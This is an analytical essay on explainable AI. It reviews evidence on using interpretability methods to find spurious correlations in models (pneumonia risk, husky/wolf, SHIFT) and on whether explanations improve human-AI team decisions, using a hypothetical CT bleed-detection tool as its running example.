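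The researchers discovered the asthma pattern that Lipton describes because they also tested a method that learned readable rules. They found the asthma rule implausible and traced it to the hospitals' practice of sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to fix that, for instance by removing the asthma input, but they shelved the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead, because anyone could find and change its asthma weight.

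The additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted two decades later used the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It calculates the probability of death, $p$, from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

where $\beta_0$ is a baseline, each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, and each $f_{ij}$ is a small heat map for a pair of inputs. The model had 56 of these terms, few enough for a doctor to look through them all. It was also slightly more accurate than the other methods in their comparison, so readability cost nothing here.

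The asthma term was negative, as expected. So were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had flagged in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, get earlier and more aggressive care. According to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, without anyone knowing. I think the strongest argument for readable models in debugging is that people can see every term, so they can find faults they weren't looking for.

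Repairing the model is easy, but someone has to decide how asthma should affect the predicted risk. In a made-up example, a patient's terms add up to −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and asthma contributes −0.5 of that. Deleting the asthma term raises her predicted risk to 15%, while changing it to +0.5 raises it to 23%. The data aren't enough to tell which is closer to her true risk, because they include few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Deleting the input and retraining is also riskier than editing the curve, since the new model could learn the same pattern from a related input such as wheezing.

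Checking the repair is harder still, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care as the training patients. The repaired model may well score worse on them, and a developer who looked only at test accuracy might undo the repair. Some users wouldn't want the repair. In slides for another talk, Caruana (2022) describes the original as a good model for health insurers.

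### The husky and the wolf

Most complex models have no list of terms to read, so developers turn to explanations produced afterwards. The classic evidence that these help is an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

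Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photos as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photos.

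| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are big changes, but some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the photos for longer, because no comparison group took a second look without explanations. Nearly half of the students had already mentioned snow before seeing the explanations. Snow is also easy to see and name, which made this a favourable case for LIME.

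In a second experiment, people used explanations to correct a model as well as to examine it. A text classifier separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 57% on websites about the same subjects, because it had relied on clues such as authors' names. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers with no machine-learning background to read LIME's lists of important words and mark the ones to remove. After three rounds of deletion and retraining, which took each chain of workers about 11 minutes in total, the classifier was much more accurate on the websites.

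Workers removed more of the bad words when an algorithm chose varied examples for them than when the examples were random. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also treats the choice of examples as crucial. An explanation can't expose a fault if the developer never sees a case where it occurs.

### Which faults do heatmaps expose?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and examined the resulting heatmaps.

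| Fault | How they created it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | The background stood out |
| Wrong labels | Flipped the labels of 10% of training images | An image's heatmap looked similar whether its label was right or wrong |
| Damaged model | Reset some of the trained weights | Several methods gave nearly the same heatmaps as before, as in the 2018 sanity checks |
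| Unfamiliar images | Applied models to images unlike their training data | Some heatmaps looked normal |

So heatmaps exposed one of the four faults fairly well, but people didn't always act on it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to imagine they were quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With three kinds of heatmap, the background model got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3, while a sound model got 4, 4 and 3. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the photo, but some recommended the model anyway.

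They rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong, and the heatmaps had little influence. Checking predictions is a reasonable way to judge a dog classifier, but it doesn't help with a model that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons, which is when a developer most needs an explanation.

### When nobody suspects the fault

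The students in the husky experiment knew to ask how the classifier told the animals apart, and the cue was easy to see. Hospital staff checking a model may have neither advantage. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. They then asked whether explanations would reveal such a problem to an engineer who did not already suspect it.

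They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos after adding an artificial signal to one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on signal $s$, they took images that it had not assigned to the class $c$ associated with that signal, added the signal and measured

$$P\bigl(f(x+s)=c \;\big|\; f(x)\neq c\bigr)$$

A model counted as faulty if adding the signal moved more than 85% of the images into that class, and as normal if no signal moved more than 10%.

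Heatmaps can confirm the engineer's suspicion if she already suspects the tag and looks at tagged X-rays. On the hand X-rays, the faulty model's heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. But heatmaps of a normal model, which didn't use the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a fault. Covering the tag and running the model again would be a better test, and it takes almost no effort.

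An overseer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On those X-rays, the faulty model's heatmaps differed somewhat from the normal model's. But she has only one model, so she can't make that comparison, and an unusual heatmap of an untagged X-ray wouldn't lead her to suspect tags.

Blur was harder to detect. Neither the heatmaps nor TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept that the user defines with examples, reliably revealed it, even when the researchers knew it was there. This is a problem for the CT tool, because a scanner's influence on an image is probably more like blur than like a tag. It might be a slightly different grain across the whole scan, with no one spot for a heatmap to highlight.

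Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median willingness to recommend each dog-breed model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
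|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, and an undecided reviewer is of little use to a hospital. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. The influential training images left people equally unenthusiastic about both models.

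The question is still open. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals. Another approach is to analyse many heatmaps together instead of waiting for a person to notice something odd in one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) does this with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which it uses to sort cases into subgroups that nobody has labelled in advance. A person still has to work out what each subgroup has in common and whether it matters.

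### Repairing a model through its internals

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) proposed SHIFT, a procedure for finding and correcting what a classifier has wrongly learned. A person examines the features the classifier relies on, decides which are irrelevant to the task, and switches them off. In principle, she can do this without knowing in advance what is wrong.

They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies with labels for occupation and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. They built one on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and repaired it as follows:

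1. They used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations into features, and estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's error on the training data. This left 67 features.
2. They looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly, and at the words it made more or less likely.
3. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the job of telling professors from nurses. One of these responded to female-associated words in women's biographies. A feature for nursing terms stayed.
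4. They set the 55 features to zero.
5. As an optional last step, they retrained the final layer of the classifier on the same biased data.

The first step would be slow if they had to switch off every feature separately. For a feature with strength $a_i$ and a classifier error $m$, they could estimate the effect from a gradient:

$$m(a_i:=0)-m(a_i)\;\approx\;-a_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

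This gives estimates for all the features at once, and Marks and colleagues used a more careful version where the simple one was inaccurate.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Before the repair, it identified the profession correctly 62% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time. Switching off the features raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and cut the match with gender to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Retraining raised accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

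Switching off the features that the human judges picked gave the same overall accuracy as switching off the 55 features that had the most effect on gender, which were chosen with the help of the balanced data. But the judges were the researchers, and they knew that the dataset was a standard test of gender bias. The experiment shows that people can recognise gender features when they see them, but it's weaker evidence that a developer would recognise a fault she hadn't imagined, such as a model's reliance on the grain of a particular scanner.

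### Does SHIFT beat simpler methods?

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) repeated the test on two larger models from Google. The table gives accuracy on profession, then accuracy for whichever of the four groups (male nurses, for example) had the lowest score.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9% / 24.4% | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
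| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% / 67.7% | 90.1% / 86.8% | 94.7% / 91.5% |
| Probe on a few autoencoder features | 84.0% / 70.0% | 90.5% / 87.5% | 95.0% / 91.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% / 76.0% | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% / 89.0% | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% / 91.4% | 95.1% / 91.7% | 95.7% / 90.5% |

The concept bottleneck is the simplest of these repairs, and it doesn't require anyone to read features. In the original experiment, Marks and colleagues chose 20 words related to the two jobs, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and let the classifier use only how closely each biography matched those words.

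On the larger models, this easily beat SHIFT without retraining. Switching off features had removed the gender signal there too, but it apparently also damaged the information about professions, which retraining then restored. With retraining, SHIFT did clearly better on the middle model but almost the same on the largest. A developer who can list the legitimate evidence in advance may therefore gain little from reading features. That evidence is easy to list when telling professors from nurses, but harder to list for a CT scan, where much of it is texture and shape.

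Yin and colleagues were promoting their own method, which selects features with a regression instead of estimating their causal effects. With retraining, it did about as well as SHIFT, and on the largest model it took 107 seconds compared with SHIFT's 908. Neither figure includes the time people spent reading the features, which is likely to be the slowest part. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated that step with a language model or a probe. But the probe must be trained on examples of the spurious signal, so it only works for a fault someone has already identified.

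Testing the classifier on each group separately is an even simpler way to discover this particular fault, because an accuracy of 4% for one group is obvious. Neither experiment measured whether a developer who didn't know about the gender problem would find it faster by reading features than by testing each group.

Subgroup testing requires the developer to think of the right groups and to have cases that break the pattern. If every scan with a bleed came from one machine, no subgroup in her data could separate the bleed from the machine. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for this situation, where the case for reading a model's internals is strongest. But they used balanced data to show that the repair worked. A developer without such data could make the repair but would have trouble checking whether it had worked.

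Reading the training data is the other obvious baseline, but it is less dependable than it sounds. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup posts without noticing the serious problems in the data. Interpretability tools can make this reading more systematic. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu 3, an open language model, and looked for features of prompts that tended to occur with particular features of responses. Mathematical prompts occurred with a feature for "hope", because the training answers to maths questions contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Nobody had labelled the data or guessed the pattern beforehand. The pattern was only a hypothesis about what Tulu had learned, and the researchers then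 had to test it on the model.

Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results elsewhere. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that they show promise when data are scarce or corrupted, especially if the spurious feature is simple, but often fail on data unlike the model's training data. This is a serious weakness for debugging, because spurious correlations cause errors when the data change.

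### Who can do this work?

A developer has the training data, the model's weights and days to investigate. She can switch off a feature, retrain the model and run it on thousands of cases. But she often lacks the knowledge to recognise a wrong pattern. A negative curve for asthma looks like any other negative curve to a programmer, and it took people who understood pneumonia care to see the danger.

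The radiologist has that knowledge but almost none of the rest. Even the quickest of these exercises required several minutes and a set of chosen examples, which she doesn't have on a busy shift. She is also badly placed to notice a pattern across patients. Suppose the tool misses 5% of bleeds in general but 20% of those from one scanner. If she sees ten bleeds from that scanner, there is an 11% chance that the tool misses none of them. A safety officer who collects 100 such bleeds can expect about 20 misses instead of 5, which is enough to show that something is wrong without any explanation of the model.

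This suggests involving clinicians in debugging, but away from the worklist. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes how a domain expert can mark the concepts that a model shouldn't use, so that the developer can retrain it without them. The expert can also keep a concept that looks spurious if she knows it will remain reliable in practice, a judgement that an automatic method can't make. For the CT tool, a few radiologists could spend an afternoon with the developer reviewing the model's features or a varied set of its errors. The radiologist on shift can still help with the first step of the loop by recording why she overrode a flag, as long as someone reads what she writes.

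## Do explanations improve the decisions of human-AI teams?

On shift, the radiologist needs explanations to help her decide whether to follow the CT tool on the scan in front of her. In more than a hundred experiments on people making decisions with AI advice, adding explanations has not, on average, led to noticeably better decisions than showing people the AI's recommendation alone. Explanations often make people follow the AI more, including when it is wrong.

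### Trust and satisfaction

Many studies of explanations ask people how much they trust the AI. This is easy to do, but it measures an attitude rather than reliance, which is what a person does. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that trust and reliance can differ. Someone might distrust a bank's adviser but decide that following the advice is still the best option, or trust an adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

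People's reported reliance on an AI only roughly predicts how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.43, which means reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Reported reliance tended to be higher among people who made more use of the AI's explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence.

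Even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't show whether explanations improve decisions, because more trust isn't always better. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that explanations should give people the right amount of trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. This weak correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust, and it doesn't show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

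Satisfaction can mislead in the same way. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people AI help with questions from the American law school admission test. Of those who saw explanations written by a person, 63% found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Tests of counterfactual simulatability measure whether people can predict what a model will do. That isn't enough either, since a person may predict a model's answer without knowing whether it is right.

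### Two rates of reliance

A more direct measure is how often people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. But if the radiologist and the tool both see a bleed, nobody can tell whether she relied on the tool or on her own eyes. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide alone, show them the AI's advice, and let them decide again. They then look only at cases where the first decision and the advice differed, and calculate two rates:

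$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the AI's correct answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{cases where the person kept her own correct answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong}}$$

Suppose a trainee radiologist reads 100 difficult scans before seeing what the tool makes of them. She gets 70 right and the tool gets 80 right:

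| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trainee right** | 58 | 12 |
| **Trainee wrong** | 22 | 8 |

Each scan either shows a bleed or doesn't, so when both are wrong they agree. If she keeps her answer whenever they agree, her final number of correct decisions is

$$58+22\times\text{relative AI reliance}+12\times\text{relative self-reliance}$$

The table compares three made-up outcomes. A persuasive explanation makes the overseer follow the tool more often, whether or not it is right. A discriminating explanation helps her tell when the tool is right and when it is wrong.

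| | Switches to the tool when it is right | Refuses to switch when it is wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 11 of 22 | 9 of 12 | 78 |
| Persuasive explanation | 20 of 22 | 3 of 12 | 81 |
| Discriminating explanation | 18 of 22 | 10 of 12 | 86 |

With the persuasive explanation, the team makes three more correct decisions than before and one more than the tool alone, which counts as synergy. Researchers who reported only accuracy would have called the explanation a success. But the trainee now catches only 3 of the tool's errors, down from 9. If the hospital put her there to catch those errors, the explanation has made her much worse at her job.

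Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate if it produces synergy, so reliance under the persuasive explanation would count as appropriate. That makes sense if all errors are equally bad and only the total matters. For oversight, it's safer to report both rates, as Schemmer and colleagues also do, and check whether the person follows right advice more often than wrong advice. Without an explanation, the trainee switches to the AI's answer for 50% of the scans where she should and 25% of those where she shouldn't, a gap of 25 percentage points. The persuasive explanation narrows the gap to 16 points, and the discriminating one widens it to 65.

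When the tool is better than the trainee, the team achieves synergy only if she catches more of the tool's wrong calls than she overrides correct ones. In the example, without an explanation, she catches 9 wrong calls and overrides 11 correct ones, so the team does worse than the tool. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive general conditions of this kind in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and conclude that synergy depends on whether either side can identify and correct the other's errors.

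### What explanations do to the two rates

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that LIME rated most influential. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on half of them. They didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

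| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Final accuracy | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The explanations led people to switch correctly to the AI's answer more often, without significantly reducing how often they correctly refused it. A researcher who had measured only trust would have concluded that the explanations had no effect. The result is encouraging, but the increase only just reached statistical significance and the team didn't achieve synergy.

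The high rate of self-reliance is also weak evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, though Schemmer and colleagues interpret it that way. People who saw only the AI's verdict mostly stuck to their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. They switched to the AI's answer on 30% of the reviews where they should have and 28% of those where they shouldn't have. With explanations, the figures were 39% and 31%, a wider gap but still small.

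Explanations have affected these rates differently in other experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples led to more correct switches than feature-based explanations, but fewer correct refusals than no explanation. The estimates were very imprecise, and the fall in correct refusals could have been anywhere from 1% to 25%. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 participants classified images. Explanations shown next to confidence scores had the opposite effect, making participants better at refusing wrong advice and worse at accepting correct advice.

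*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. The interventions that researchers tested, which included explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies.

### Explanations against confidence scores

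Early studies often found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in these studies, the AI was usually much better at the task than the people. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's explained advice, but the AI alone was more accurate still, at 87%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people follow it will raise their accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether explanations improved people's judgement or only persuaded them to follow the AI.

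Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which the AI and the people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each group. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some judged 50 book reviews, and others answered 20 questions from the law school admission test. The researchers picked examples so that the AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions right, close to what people scored without help in pilot studies. Workers earned a larger bonus for getting more than 90% of the reviews right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI. After each answer, they learned whether they were right.

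One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often the AI was actually right. The remaining groups saw this and one of three kinds of explanation:

- reasons for the recommended answer only
- reasons for the two most likely answers
- reasons for the recommended answer, with reasons for the alternative added only when the AI was unsure.

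For the reviews, the explanations were words that LIME highlighted or phrases that one of the researchers picked out. For the law school questions, a researcher wrote the explanations from a test preparation book because no automated method produced reasonable ones.

Every group with AI help was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were 89% accurate, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. But adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 88% when people also saw reasons for the recommended answer. Phrases hand-picked by the researcher did no better than those chosen by LIME, which suggests that the explanations didn't fail merely because a machine had made them.

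Two opposing effects nearly cancelled out in the averages. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The persuasive explanation in the trainee's example works the same way. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing several obvious ones made them more sceptical.

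Showing people both sides when the AI was unsure made them agree with it less often in those cases. But this didn't significantly improve their accuracy, since a person who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

This is the clearest test of whether explanations add anything to a good confidence score, and for these tasks they apparently didn't. It leaves open whether explanations would help when the score is bad. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's confidence before showing it, so their participants saw better scores than a hospital with a badly calibrated tool would have. The participants were also laypeople doing a short paid task, with far less training than a radiologist.

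### Averages across experiments

Meta-analyses combine results from many experiments and often use Hedges' $g$ to compare those results across tasks. Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) draws on nine articles with comparable data. People who got AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone ($g$ = 0.59), but about the same as people who got AI advice without explanations ($g$ = 0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). The analysis counted confidence scores as a kind of explanation, so it provides little evidence on whether other explanations help more than confidence scores, the comparison Bansal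 and colleagues made.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest analysis, covering 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

| Comparison | Hedges' $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
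| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI help usually made people better at the task, but the team usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to either result. They suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and confidence scores and more to how people and AI divide the work.

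That advice may go too far. The analysis compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and these also differed in their tasks and participants. Results varied widely between experiments, so explanations could have helped in some settings and done harm in others even though the average effect was near zero. The analysis also measured overall performance, so it would miss a change like the one in the trainee's example, where accuracy rose slightly while the number of errors caught fell by two-thirds.

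Team performance depended heavily on how skilled people were relative to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the team was 69% accurate, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were 81% accurate and the team was 90% accurate, better than either people or the AI alone. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the radiologist's training may improve the team's decisions more than any heatmap would.

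### Does feedback make explanations useful?

In most of these experiments, people had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and didn't tell participants the correct answer after each decision. Only 10 of the 74 included such feedback.

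When people had explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative ($g$ = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, the estimate was positive ($g$ = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when feedback lets people learn to check the AI's reliability.

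This is plausible. If the CT tool keeps highlighting calcifications as bleeds, a radiologist who learns the final diagnosis each time can work out what that kind of heatmap means. Without the diagnosis, she can't tell whether a heatmap is informative or misleading.

But the evidence is much weaker than the conclusion. The positive estimate rests on 24 effects, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback, and its interval includes zero and a small loss. More importantly, none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose easier tasks, pay more for accuracy or match the AI's skill to the participants'. The pattern remained when Berger and colleagues adjusted, one at a time, for the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences between studies.

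In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants got feedback after every case. Those who saw explanations achieved synergy, but so did those who saw only a confidence score. Such a study raises the average for "explanations with feedback" even though the explanations added no measurable benefit beyond the confidence score. To separate the effects of explanations and feedback, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive both, only one, or neither, and follow them long enough to see whether they learn.

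A hospital would also struggle to give feedback that helps. Berger and colleagues note that people learn little when feedback is late or noisy. A radiologist may not hear for days whether a suspected bleed was real, and she may never hear about one that she and the tool both missed.

### Explanations written by language models

The older experiments mostly used highlighted words and bar charts as explanations. A language model can instead write a paragraph that reads like a colleague's reasoning. People can easily find such a paragraph convincing, but the experiments with hints showed that it may leave out what led the model to its answer.

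*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested natural-language explanations with two ways of presenting the AI's advice. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one presentation and 3.8 with the other. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the paper, the overall gain should not be read as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, people who follow it slightly more often will make better decisions on average, even if they are no better at judging its advice.

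Letting people question the AI doesn't seem to prevent overreliance. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Some explored SHAP scores, counterfactuals and other explanations on a dashboard, while others got the same information by chatting with an assistant. The people who chatted understood the system slightly better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. Overreliance was greater when a language model powered the assistant. The researchers think the likely cause is an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

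The most worrying result comes from *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment with 228 evaluators who knew the job. They made 3,002 decisions on 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each idea, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially its rejections. They agreed more when the rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. But the rationales led to no better decisions than the recommendations alone.

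A revised version of the paper, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is more critical of explanations. It reports that bare recommendations improved evaluators' decisions, while recommendations with rationales didn't. The rationales reduced "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly rejects a bad recommendation. As a result, evaluators turned down more ideas that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The paper attributes this to people "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

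This experiment used the expert panel's opinion as the correct answer, and nobody yet knows which ideas would have succeeded. Experts can disagree far more about a new business idea than about whether a CT scan shows blood. Still, the mechanism isn't specific to business ideas. A tool's fluent explanation of why a scan shows no bleed could just as easily give a tired radiologist a reason to stop looking.

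### Do doctors respond differently?

Doctors may know enough to recognize a bad explanation. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis, some also saw a language model's explanation, and some saw images of similar conditions.

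Laypeople followed the explanations whether the AI was right or wrong. When it was right, explanations improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other kinds of help did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. Explanations also often made them more confident in wrong answers.

The physicians were harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the diagnosis alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But with explanations, their confidence better matched whether they were right. Accuracy scores don't capture this benefit, which could matter in a hospital because doctors can then seek second opinions on the cases they are more likely to get wrong.

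This experiment used pictures and was not a clinical trial with patients. A trial that compares doctors with and without an AI tool can show whether the tool is worth buying, but it can't isolate the effect of the explanations. To do that, a trial has to give both groups the same tool and switch off the explanations for one group.

Such a trial would have to be large, because it depends on cases the tool gets wrong. Suppose the CT tool errs on 5% of scans, radiologists normally catch half of those errors, and the hospital wants to know whether heatmaps lower that share to 40%. By the usual statistical standards, each group would need about 390 errors, or 7,800 scans. The number would be higher if some radiologists were much better at catching errors than others. A hospital could get an answer sooner by testing radiologists on old scans that include many of the tool's known mistakes, but radiologists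 who see that many errors in an afternoon may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

### When the AI is the better decision-maker

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were weak by today's standards. Bansal and colleagues' model got about a third of its law school questions wrong, and current language models do far better. We can therefore learn little from the 2020 accuracy figures about a team with a current model. The conditions for synergy still apply, but they are much harder to meet with a current model.

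Suppose a better CT tool gets 980 of 1,000 scans right and a radiologist alone gets 880. They are both right on 870 scans and both wrong on 10. Only the radiologist is right on another 10, and only the tool is right on the remaining 110. If she catches 8 of the 10 tool errors she could catch, the team beats the tool alone only if she overrides the tool on at most 7 of those 110 scans. She would have to accept its correct advice on at least 103 of them, or about 94%. In the trainee's example, someone who caught 9 of the 12 errors would have had to accept only 64% of such advice.

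Persuasive explanations look even better with a tool this good. Suppose that without explanations, the radiologist switches to the tool's answer on 60 of the 110 scans where she should and catches 8 of the tool's errors, which gives 938 correct decisions. If explanations persuade her to switch on 105 of the 110 but she then catches only 1 error, she makes 976 correct decisions. An experiment would show a large improvement from explanations, but the radiologist would be approving nearly everything, and the team would still make four more errors than the tool alone.

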